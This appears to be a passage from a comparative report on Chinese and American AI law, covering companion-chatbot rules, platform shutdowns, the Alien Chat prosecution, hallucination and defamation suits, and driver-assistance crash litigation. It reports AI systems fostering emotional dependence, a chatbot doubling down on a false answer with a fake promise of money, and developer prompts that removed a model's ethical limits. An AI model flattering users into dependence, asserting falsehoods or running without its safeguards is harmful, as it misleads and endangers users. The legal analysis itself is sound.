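The final text does not settle whether the rules cover general-purpose chatbots that people use as companions. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, had confided in ChatGPT, which the company did not sell as a companion. If a Chinese teenager did the same with a general assistant, the company could argue that it offers a tool, and the regulator could reply that months of intimate conversation count as continuing emotional interaction. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, list unclear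 definitions among the text's main faults. They also criticise the drafters for identifying vulnerable users by age alone and would add mental condition. This criticism is reasonable, since several of the people whose deaths led to the American lawsuits were adults.

The final rules gave companies most of what they could have hoped for on training data. Chinese standards had let companies train on users' conversations by default as long as users could opt out, and almost all companies did. The draft would have required them to get consent first. Singer and Sheehan called this the heaviest burden in the draft and a prime candidate for softening. The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, which in Chinese law includes health, religious belief and all personal information about children under 14. A user's account of her depression would qualify, but her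 views on football probably would not, and the company has to tell the two apart.

The CAC also dropped the human takeover requirement, which would have required trained staff at all hours. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. But the CAC kept the duty to alert someone outside. American companies have resisted a general duty of that kind. A companion provider in China would break the rules if it saw a user clearly threatening suicide and told nobody, which Mathias Habib's father says happened with ChatGPT.

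The final text is stricter than the draft for minors. The draft would have allowed the 15-year-old in the earlier example to have a virtual girlfriend if his mother agreed, but companies now may not offer him one even with her consent. The final text is looser for elderly users. The draft banned services from imitating their relatives, perhaps because of the risk of fraud, but the final text applies this ban only to minors and encourages companion services for the elderly.

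The removal of a reporting requirement drew less attention. Under the draft, a company that found a serious safety danger to a user had to report it to the authorities. The final text instead requires a company that finds a serious danger in its service to limit or suspend the service and keep records. Officials might therefore not learn of the danger until the company's next safety assessment, unless a user complains first.

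### The duties now in force

A provider may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also may not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. The service cannot have the goal of replacing users' social lives or controlling their minds. These prohibitions cover much of what the American families allege against GPT-4o.

They are also the hardest to enforce. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, that nobody has set a numerical threshold for when a service induces addiction or when a person should step in (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026). Companies therefore have to guess where the limits are. While the CAC was still revising the draft, TC260 called for proposals for a technical standard, which might supply the numbers.

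Other duties are easier to check. The service must make clear to users that they are talking to AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of dependence. It must remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, whereas the draft had called for a reminder to stop and rest. Unlike California's break reminder, China's also applies to adults. Users must also be able to leave at once, without the chatbot trying to keep them talking.

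Providers must identify users who are minors and switch them to a minors' mode. Guardians can then receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. All users must register and give necessary details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required such contacts only for minors and the elderly.

A company must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office when it launches a companion service, when it adds companion features, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Since every launch requires an assessment, the user thresholds matter mostly for services that were running before July. The assessment covers how the company handles users in crisis, how long people use the service and how old they are. Unlike the ordinary filing, it deals with prolonged use as well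 as single answers. The rules do not require anyone to publish the results.

Provincial officials review the reports on paper each year and can inspect a company on site. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. The app store checks give officials a way to reach small developers, but they would not stop people from using a website or an app already on their phones.

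The final text also lets users copy their chat records, whereas the draft had offered only deletion. A saved copy would help an injured user who goes to court, where chat logs are likely to be the main evidence.

### The big platforms withdraw

The three largest companies in the market removed their user-made characters before or on the day the rules took effect. Chinese platforms call these characters "agents" (智能体), the same word they use for software that carries out tasks, which is why many headlines referred to AI agents shutting down. Tencent closed the feature in Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that Doubao's characters would go offline on 15 July. Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba removed Qwen's characters in stages, finishing on 15 July.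 The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* reported that NetEase closed a separate companion app, Miaoshi, on 14 July.

The Decoder's headline is overstated. The rules do not ban AI companions for adults, and the companies did not cite an official order. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice gave "product adjustment" as the reason. The timing leaves little doubt that the rules influenced the shutdowns, but the companies had a choice, and shutting down the agents cost less than complying.

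Zhang said users had created so many characters that the platforms could not check whether each one had turned into a companion, so they closed access to the feature to be safe. Another analyst, Tian Feng, said Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user thresholds, so their operators would have been responsible for an unlimited number of characters written by strangers. The platforms also had a commercial reason, since casual chat with characters uses a lot of computing power and earns little, according to an analysis relayed by 聯合新聞網's *中國15日實施AI服務新規 豆包千問智慧體功能下架*, a report from Taiwan. According to the same report, Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, a companion app that ByteDance also owns. ByteDance therefore moved the risk out of its main product but stayed in the companion business.

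On social media, some users wrote that a relationship they had built over years was gone in a day, that they cried every day, or that they could not go on living, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Segye Ilbo. Ma and Zhang found a more mixed reaction on Weibo, where other users thought the company had made a sensible business decision. We can't tell from such posts how many people were in real danger, but they point to a weakness in the rules, which require a company to give notice before it ends a companion service but not to help the people who depend on it. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and let users export their conversations until 15 October, when the company was to delete them permanently.

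Users also complained about money. On 15 July the Beijing News found 344 complaints about "agents" on a consumer complaints site. One user had bought an "AI girlfriend" membership with unlimited chat and then learned that he needed a more expensive one. Another, who claimed to be a minor, complained that the app had restricted the romantic character he had paid to unlock, a restriction the new rules require.

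### What smaller apps and regulators did

Many users moved to other apps, and some discussed how to carry over a character's personality or get around those apps' limits. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reported on these discussions and on the newspaper's tests of several of the apps on the day the rules took effect. The notice that a character was AI often appeared in small grey letters that almost blended into the background. In Xingye, one of the most popular apps, a message about newly recorded "secrets" appeared after ten exchanges with a character, and reading them cost about 4 yuan. When the newspaper called the number Xingye listed for reporting harmful content, it was out of service.

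Companies that sell AI companions have a strong commercial interest in keeping people talking. Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, had 1.39 million paying users in the first three quarters of 2025 and brought in 35.1% of their parent company's revenue.

Protections for minors had improved unevenly. Xingye's minors' mode offered few characters, required a guardian's identity number and was unavailable from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Two other apps, EVE and MoMood, required identity checks for adults. Some mainstream apps still did not require a check, so minors could use them.

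Before the rules took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters tested several apps in late April and early May. They found minors' modes that a user could skip with one tap, sexual dialogue from built-in characters, and intimate scenes for sale. On 28 May the local CAC office in Hangzhou's Yuhang district told the newspaper that it had made one of the apps, EchoMe, leave the app stores to fix its faults. MoMood suspended its service from 21 May and returned with age checks. A third app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, had added identity checks by 15 July but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

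On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. Its first targets included AI apps that create harmful characters and produce suggestive content. In the second stage, officials were to check whether children could get out of minors' modes and whether app stores' sections for minors contained unsuitable apps. The newspaper presented the campaign as a result of its investigation. That link is weaker than in the EchoMe case, where the local office confirmed it, because the CAC runs a similar campaign most summers.

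None of these July reports mentions a fine under the new rules. Officials relied on removals, instructions to companies and the campaign. The rules set small fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a company that refuses to correct a breach or commits a serious one, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. Any heavier penalty has to come from another statute. An order to stop the service would cost most companies far more than the fine.

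### The Alien Chat prosecution

The best-known Chinese court case about an AI companion is a criminal prosecution for obscenity. Alien Chat, an app launched in 2023, let users design characters and talk to them in private. It closed in 2024 after police detained its developers. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two of them of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced the main developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

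The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom about 24,000 had paid, and had collected more than 3 million yuan in fees. According to Chinese newspaper reports of the judgment, investigators sampled the chats of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of 12,495 conversation segments, or 29%, as obscene. The court held that the developers' system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user speaks, had removed the model's ethical limits and enabled it to keep producing obscene text. It therefore regarded the developers as producers of the text, even though users had steered the conversations.

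Both men appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned without a decision. The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier and more human, and that the developers had not intended to produce pornography.

The hearing set off a public argument among lawyers. The court applied Article 363 of the Criminal Law, which covers people who produce, copy, publish, sell or spread obscene material for profit. Legislators wrote it with books, films and recordings in mind, and critics of the verdict doubted that it fits a private chat. They argued that the text exists only because a particular user asked for it, that nobody else reads it, and that the developer does not know in advance what it will contain. On that view the user is at least as much its author as the developer, yet Chinese law does not make it a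 crime for an adult to write an obscene story for himself.

Supporters of the verdict replied that the service's effect on society was not private, because anyone who paid could use it. They also argued that a developer who removes a model's safeguards and charges for the result has done more than supply a neutral tool. The prompts are the strongest evidence for this position. If the defence is right about their purpose, the case for intent is much weaker, and the dispute depends on how a model responds to particular instructions, which judges cannot easily assess without expert help.

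Chinese courts set sentences for this offence partly by the number of items, such as images, articles or messages. Chats are also hard to count, because a segment of chat is not an obvious unit and dividing the same conversations differently would give a different total.

Unlike the American suits, the Alien Chat case involved no user or parent who claimed to be a victim, and the public debate started around the time of the appeal, about four months after the sentences. Developers learned from the case that they could go to prison for explicit chat, whereas the fines for encouraging dependence are modest. The case may also partly explain why large platforms did not want to be responsible for characters that strangers had written.

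### The Chinese rules and California's SB 243

China and California impose some of the same requirements on companion services, but only California's SB 243 gives individuals a right to sue over violations. A parent in China who wants compensation must use general civil law and can at most cite a breach of the rules as evidence of fault. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work better for continuing harm to individuals and detailed technical rules for larger threats, though they stress that neither model has been tested at scale. If they are right, China has chosen the less suitable tool for this harm. However, its rules require a company to act when it sees a user in danger, while a damages claim comes after the injury.

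| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service in mainland China that imitates a person and offers continuing emotional interaction | A companion chatbot offered to users in California |
| Main duties | No inducing of dependence; reminders every two hours; no virtual partners or relatives for minors; intervention in a crisis and a call to a guardian or emergency contact; safety assessment | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; a published plan on suicidal content; for known minors, reminders every three hours and steps against sexually explicit images; yearly reports from July 2027 |
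| Enforcer | The CAC and other agencies, with app stores checking compliance | Injured users, through the courts |
| Remedy | Orders to correct or stop the service, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan paid to the state | The user's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees |

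## False statements by chatbots in Chinese and American courts

A language model can produce a false statement in the same confident style as a true one, an error known as a hallucination. Courts in both China and the United States have ruled on lawsuits over such errors. In China, a user who received a wrong answer lost his case, while a lawyer whom an AI feature described as a convict won an apology. In the best-known American ruling, a man whom ChatGPT had accused of embezzlement lost his case.

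### Two Chinese judgments

In June 2025 a man whom the Hangzhou Internet Court identified only as Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. It gave him wrong information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong. Liang pasted in the university's admissions information, and the chatbot then conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to Song and Wu (2026) in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*.

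The judges first considered the promise. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can bind themselves by a declaration of intent, and the judges found that the company had not used the chatbot to convey one. They also thought that Liang had no reasonable ground for relying on a randomly generated offer.

Because the judges classed the chatbot as a service and not a product, Liang had to show that the company was at fault. They set out three duties for providers. A provider must strictly screen content that the law forbids. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and add a specific warning where an answer could affect someone's major interests. It must also use the industry's normal accuracy techniques, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before it answers.

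The company had posted warnings and used retrieval. The court also counted its completed state filing in its favour, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. That was generous, because the filing's scored tests mostly cover forbidden content and hardly cover accuracy. Liang had no evidence of a loss, and the judges did not think the error had influenced his application. They dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

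The second case began in September 2024, when Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his name on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Its "AI smart answer" feature displayed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe beside a false statement that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. Li sent Baidu a formal letter and complained through a company phone line and a Beijing government hotline, but the false text never fully disappeared, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). He sued for 1 million yuan (about $147,000) and an apology at the top of Baidu's website.

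Baidu argued that nobody could foresee a hallucination and that the law should not punish a company for the limits of a young technology. The trial court held Baidu liable for the AI answer, because its own software had combined the text and the photograph, but not for the suggested search terms that linked Li to a conviction, because they came mainly from other users' searches. The court ordered a written apology but awarded no damages. Legal Daily attributes the lack of damages to the early stage of the technology and Baidu's later corrections, whereas World Journal's *百度AI幻覺 捏造「南京律師被判刑3年」 本尊告贏了* reports that Li had not proved his losses.

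On appeal, a judge asked why rival chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek had not made similar statements about Li. Baidu's lawyers replied that every model hallucinates and that a ruling against the company could shake the industry. They also said that some of Li's searches had been leading. Li answered that he would hardly search for his own conviction and that he had clicked on terms Baidu suggested. On 12 March 2026 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment.

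The two rulings are more consistent than they look. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) attributes the difference to how involved each company was in producing the output. This is only partly convincing, since both companies' models wrote the text. The kind of injury probably mattered more. Liang claimed a purely financial loss, for which Chinese courts look closely at whether the defendant broke a duty of care. Li's reputation is a personality right, which the Civil Code protects more strongly. An on-screen warning also protects a user like Liang, who can check the answer, more than it protects Li when a stranger looks up his name. But the Nanjing judges did not spell out a standard of fault, as a Chinese lawyer points out in an account reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Decision in China* (2026), so the next court will have little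 to follow.

The cases also became public in different ways. The Hangzhou court announced its judgment on its own WeChat account without naming the company, and had not released the full text when the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers wrote about it. Readers know Baidu's name because Li, who could argue his own case, kept pursuing the company and Chinese journalists reported it. When Baidu did not apologise after losing the appeal, he asked the court to enforce the judgment. By 22 September he said he had the letter, but his name now appeared blocked in Baidu's AI, according to NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). Blocking his name stops the false story, but it also stops true answers for clients who may look him up.

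### Four American suits

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Walters was accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit did not involve him. The journalist doubted the answer, checked it and published nothing.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in Walters's lawsuit. Two of the grounds were that a reader could not reasonably have taken the output as a statement of fact and that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, according to *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on AI and reputation by Cheng (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes. Walters conceded that he had lost no money.

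Baidu lost in Nanjing with a similar argument, that everyone knows the technology makes mistakes. But the facts also differed, because one sceptical journalist read the statement about Walters, while Baidu's statement appeared in an ordinary search for a lawyer's name.

Wolf River Electric's 2025 suit against Google is a closer American match for Li's case. The Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it is asking for more than $100 million. Google has said that mistakes happen with new technology and that it acted quickly once it learned of the error. The case had not reached a jury by the end of 2025.

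Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. In October 2025 he sued Google, alleging that its models had fabricated claims that he committed sexual crimes and other offences. The following month, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had prompted the models to produce the falsehoods and had not named anyone who believed them.

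By July 2026 the law professor Eugene Volokh knew of nine American suits of this kind. The Georgia judge did not have to decide whether Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what others post, also protects an AI company. Cheng describes three positions among American scholars. Some would extend the protection because a model recombines what third parties have written. Others would refuse it because the model writes new sentences. A third group would protect quoted extracts but not newly composed text. The Baidu court drew a similar line between suggested searches and the AI answer.

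### The Supreme People's Court Opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on AI disputes, 24 articles for judges at every level. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a judicial policy document, which ranks below a statute and a formal judicial interpretation, and that they create no new law. Lower courts are still likely to follow them. The table lists the articles that matter most for chatbots.

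| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3 | The claimant must prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise |
| 4 | Copying a person's recognisable face or voice with AI, without consent, can infringe that person's rights |
| 7 | After a proper notice, a provider must promptly stop generating the infringing content |
| 9 | Product liability applies only to AI in a physical form, such as a robot or a car |
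| 12 | A developer that denies infringing copyright must show where its training data came from and how the model was trained and works |
| 17 | A judge may draw an adverse inference against a party that withholds evidence |

To decide whether a company was at fault, judges are to consider how autonomous the system was, how transparent its technology was, what precautions the company took, and how far the user could have foreseen or controlled the harm. The Hangzhou court took a similar approach. Article 9 also confirms that court's view that a chatbot is not a product, while OpenAI and the bereaved American families still disagree about whether it is one.

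Article 7 adapts an older rule for online platforms. The Civil Code lets a platform avoid liability for a user's post if it acts promptly after a complaint, usually by deleting the post. A chatbot's answer has no fixed page to delete, so the provider must stop the chatbot from giving that answer and block the prompts that lead to it. According to Hunton, an American law firm, the complaint must include the complainant's identity and some evidence of the infringement.

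Judges may disagree over whether a company is liable for carelessness before it receives a notice. Cheng had argued in March that a chatbot's output is the provider's own act, because the provider chooses the data, the algorithm and the model. On that view, a careless company is liable from the first false sentence, even if nobody has complained. The Nanjing ruling against Baidu fits this view, although Li had complained. A company that responds to a notice within a day will now cite Article 7 as a complete defence, while the claimant will cite Article 3 and say the company was careless before she complained.

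The rules on evidence could help claimants, but less than they might appear to. Article 12 is a copyright rule, so it helps a novelist whose book a company used for training more than a person a chatbot has defamed. Courts may also order companies to hand over records from automated vehicles. In other disputes, claimants have to rely mainly on adverse inference, where the judge assumes that evidence a party withholds would have hurt that party.

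This is weaker than American discovery, which can turn up documents that nobody expected. A Chinese claimant has to know roughly what the company is hiding before she can persuade a judge to count the missing document against the company. The judge may then decide the case in her favor without anyone outside the company reading the document.

### A false criminal record in both systems

Suppose a bookkeeper applies for a job. The employer asks a chatbot about her and reads that a court convicted her of stealing from a previous firm. She has no criminal record. The employer withdraws the offer and, when she asks why, sends her a screenshot.

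The screenshot is her most valuable evidence in either country. A Chinese claimant must show that the statement reached at least one other person, because reputation is what other people think of someone. Cheng thinks she would normally have no claim if only she had seen the false answer. Volokh has argued that such output should count as published anyway, because other users can get it too. Cheng finds this unconvincing because answers vary with the user, the wording and the date, though he would make an exception for people whom strangers are likely to look up.

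The wording of the employer's question also matters. He would have taken the answer as fact if he asked what crimes she had committed, but would have known it was fiction if he asked for a story in which she robs a bank. Cheng borrows this comparison from American scholars and finds it harder to classify a request for evidence that she stole, because the model may have treated it as a writing exercise.

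In China, the bookkeeper should first write to the provider, with the screenshot and proof of her identity. Chinese law lets her demand an end to the false answers without proving fault, because reputation is a personality right. If she faces serious harm that a later judgment could not repair, she can also ask for an injunction before the case ends. According to CADE Project's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*, fake sexual images using a real person's face could qualify. A false claim that she was convicted might also qualify if she is losing jobs because of it, though she would have to persuade the judge.

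To win compensation, she has to prove fault. Cheng would look first for a broken legal duty, such as a failure to control the quality of training data, and treat the breach as negligence. If the provider had met those duties, he would ask whether the technology available at the time could have prevented the false statement. If the chatbot had searched the web, a link to a real page about a theft would give the company a good defence even if the page was wrong, but a link to a page that does not exist would point to negligence. She must also prove her loss, and the withdrawn job offer gives her better evidence than Li had.

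In the United States she would sue for defamation under state law. As a private person she would usually have to prove negligence, while a public figure must show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The company would point to the warnings on the screen, as OpenAI did when Walters sued it. She would answer that the employer believed the chatbot and acted on what it said. A letter of complaint would also help her here, because a company that kept producing the statement after reading the letter could hardly claim ignorance.

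She probably has a better chance of stopping the false answers in China, where the company has a clear duty once she complains and she can sue without proving fault. In the United States, she has a better chance of getting a large payment, usually through a settlement, and of seeing the company's documents. Her complaint would also be public there from the first day, whereas in China the public might never hear of her case unless she or the court publicised it.

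### Which claims the Opinions invite

The Opinions deal in most detail with harms that already worry the Chinese public. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) lists deepfakes, the use of AI to uncover and expose personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving automated vehicles. A woman who finds her face on a digital avatar can cite Article 4. If a shopper complains that an app charged her more because of her browsing history, the company needs a good, non-discriminatory reason for the difference.

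These articles will probably bring more disputes into court, since a lawyer can now show a client a rule that fits her problem. The Supreme People's Court can also select typical cases from these disputes, as it did with a cloned-voice case before the Opinions existed. But the Opinions do not make a claimant's filing public or give reporters access to the evidence. The public is likely to learn of disputes that a court chooses to publicise or that a determined claimant like Li takes to the press.

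No article specifically covers a death after months of conversation with a chatbot, so the family would have to argue under Article 3 that the company was at fault and that its fault contributed to the death. Evidence would also be harder to get than in a deepfake case, where the victim can present the image. The family might have the chat logs but would not know what the company's monitoring had detected.

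Existing legal material gives some help to families suing over a user's suicide. The Hangzhou judges thought that services for health, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards and take special steps to protect users. Cheng, who commented on the judgment, interprets the first duty it describes to mean that a provider is at fault whenever its chatbot produces content that the law clearly forbids, however careful the provider was. If a court treated encouragement of suicide as such content, a family would no longer have to prove carelessness. No Chinese court is known to have done so, and the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers treat liability for a user's death as an open question.

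### Who should have to prove fault

Government-linked Chinese academics have proposed that AI providers should have to prove they were not responsible for a harm. *AIGC大模型中内源性幻觉难题溯源与版权规制路径*, a Chinese journal article on hallucination and copyright, proposes a narrower rule, under which the provider would have to prove that its measures against hallucination complied with the law. Chinese law recognises this kind of shift in the burden of proof as presumed fault, and already applies it to companies that misuse personal data. The claimant shows the harm, and the company must then show that it was careful.

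The argument for extending presumed fault to chatbots is that the provider holds nearly all the evidence. Only the company knows what its tests found before release, how many similar complaints it had received and whether its filters flagged anything. If a Chinese court leaves the burden of proof on the family, they effectively have to prove what happened inside the company without being able to search its records.

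According to Zhao, the Supreme People's Court said it chose ordinary fault because it feared that heavier liability would discourage innovation while the industry was at an early stage. Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou Internet Court, similarly argued in a comment on Liang's case that strict liability could have a chilling effect. Conventional products have fixed functions and fairly predictable risks, whereas a model composes each answer afresh. Judging fault case by case would let the standard develop with the technology.

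Xiao was arguing against liability without fault, under which even a careful company pays. Her argument has less force against presumed fault, because a company with good records can still win. The Hangzhou company more or less did this by pointing to its warnings, retrieval system and filing. A stronger objection is that almost every chatbot user gets a wrong answer at some point, and if each could make the company prove its care, defending trivial claims might cost more than the users had lost.

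Presumed fault would not have changed either Chinese judgment. Liang would still have lost, because he could not show any harm, and Li won without it. It would matter most where the injury is serious, such as a death, and the evidence is internal to the company. Legislators could limit the presumption to such injuries, which would exclude most trivial claims. The victim's family would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, unless the law shifted that burden too. Judges cannot introduce presumed fault themselves, because the Civil Code allows it only where a statute provides for it. A national AI law could do so without contradicting the Opinions, since any such statute would override Article 3.

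## Car crashes, robotaxi protests and dismissed workers

The Hangzhou and Nanjing chatbot cases became public through a court's announcement and one lawyer's persistence. A car crash that killed three students in 2025, taxi drivers' complaints about driverless taxis in 2024, and claims by workers whose employers had replaced them with software all drew far more attention in China. These three kinds of dispute are evidence against the idea that Chinese disputes over AI stay hidden.

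### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. The three university students inside died. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, a feature that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible.

Xiaomi provided the early public account of the last few seconds before the crash. The company said it had given its driving and system data to the police, according to Caixin Global's *Deadly crash casts shadow over Xiaomi's EV ambitions* (2025). It also released part of the log, KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reported. The car was travelling at 116 kilometres per hour when the system detected a roadworks barrier and warned the driver. The driver took over, and the car hit the concrete at about 97 kilometres per hour.

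*Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* (Huang, 2025) reports that the victims' families asked why the doors had jammed after the collision. Xiaomi had not said whether the automatic emergency brake had worked. The students' car was the standard version, which relies on cameras and has no lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance directly. An investor in autonomous driving firms told Huang that a system with a 200-metre range should have been able to stop the car, but this one reacted only in the final second. At 116 kilometres per hour, a car covers 200 metres in about six seconds. The investor was judging from the data Xiaomi had released, not from an independent investigation.

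Relatives helped to spread the story. A victim's mother wrote on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that the doors had locked and trapped the passengers (Valiyathara, 2025, *China: Fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle claims three lives*). On 1 April the crash drew wide attention on Weibo and Xiaomi's shares fell by as much as 5%, Global Times reported. Users were angry that Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, had posted pictures of cherry blossom the day after the crash.

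State newspapers also covered the public's worries. China Daily's report, Zhao (2025), *Fatal car crash in Anhui raises public concern*, mentioned both the driving system and the risk of fire. Platforms may have deleted individual posts, but officials evidently did not try to suppress the subject. The public could not see the full evidence, however, because Xiaomi chose to release only part of the log.

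### What the ministry changed

On 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash, the industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It told them to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and said it would examine over-the-air software upgrades more closely, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025).

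Officials were already working on these rules before the crash, which gave them a reason to move faster. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* (2025) records that the ministry and the market regulator issued a notice on driver assistance and software updates on 25 February. The attached technical guide barred carmakers from names and marketing that imply a driver-assistance system can drive by itself, and told them to monitor and report accidents. At the April meeting, officials explained the notice to the companies and reinforced it. Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025) places the meeting among several moves that followed the crash.

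On 2 July 2026 the ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the functions themselves, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The question about the doors also led to a new rule. In February 2026 the ministry issued a standard that requires a mechanical release on car doors from 2027. Bloomberg's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Renews Scrutiny on Door Handle Design* (2025) had reported that in October 2025 bystanders in Chengdu could not open the doors of a burning electric car, which Chinese media identified as another SU7, and the driver died. Police suspected drunk driving, so the crash may have had nothing to do with software.

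### Benavides v. Tesla

The closest American counterpart was a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

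McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. The company argued that McGee alone was to blame, because the law and the owner's manual require the driver to stay in control. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, found that a reasonable jury could disagree and sent the main claims to trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiffs said the car should have had a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

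The most important evidence was a file that Tesla had said it could not find. Within moments of the crash, the car had sent the company a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, and then marked its own copy for deletion. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024 and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes. The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and still planned a path through the spot where the couple stood.

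Tesla's lawyer said this record proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had failed to warn him. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the file on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent to retrieve it.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Other plaintiffs have settled. In September 2026 Tesla reached a secret settlement over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California, killing the driver, according to ITHome's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*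 (2026). The judge in that case had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading.

Bloom upheld the Benavides verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business groups supporting Tesla argued in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. They also warned that punishing a company for leaving out extra safety features would discourage it from adding any.

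The point about the accelerator is the stronger one. The three features were uncommon in 2019, but since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac that watched the driver through a camera and confined hands-free driving to mapped motorways. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, the name Autopilot helps explain why he looked away.

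Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the judges to vacate the whole award, according to Curley's (2026) *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

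China's ministry changed how an entire industry advertises in three weeks. The Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict that binds only Tesla and could still be overturned, but their lawsuit made public what the Model S detected in Key Largo.

### What Chinese courts can now order

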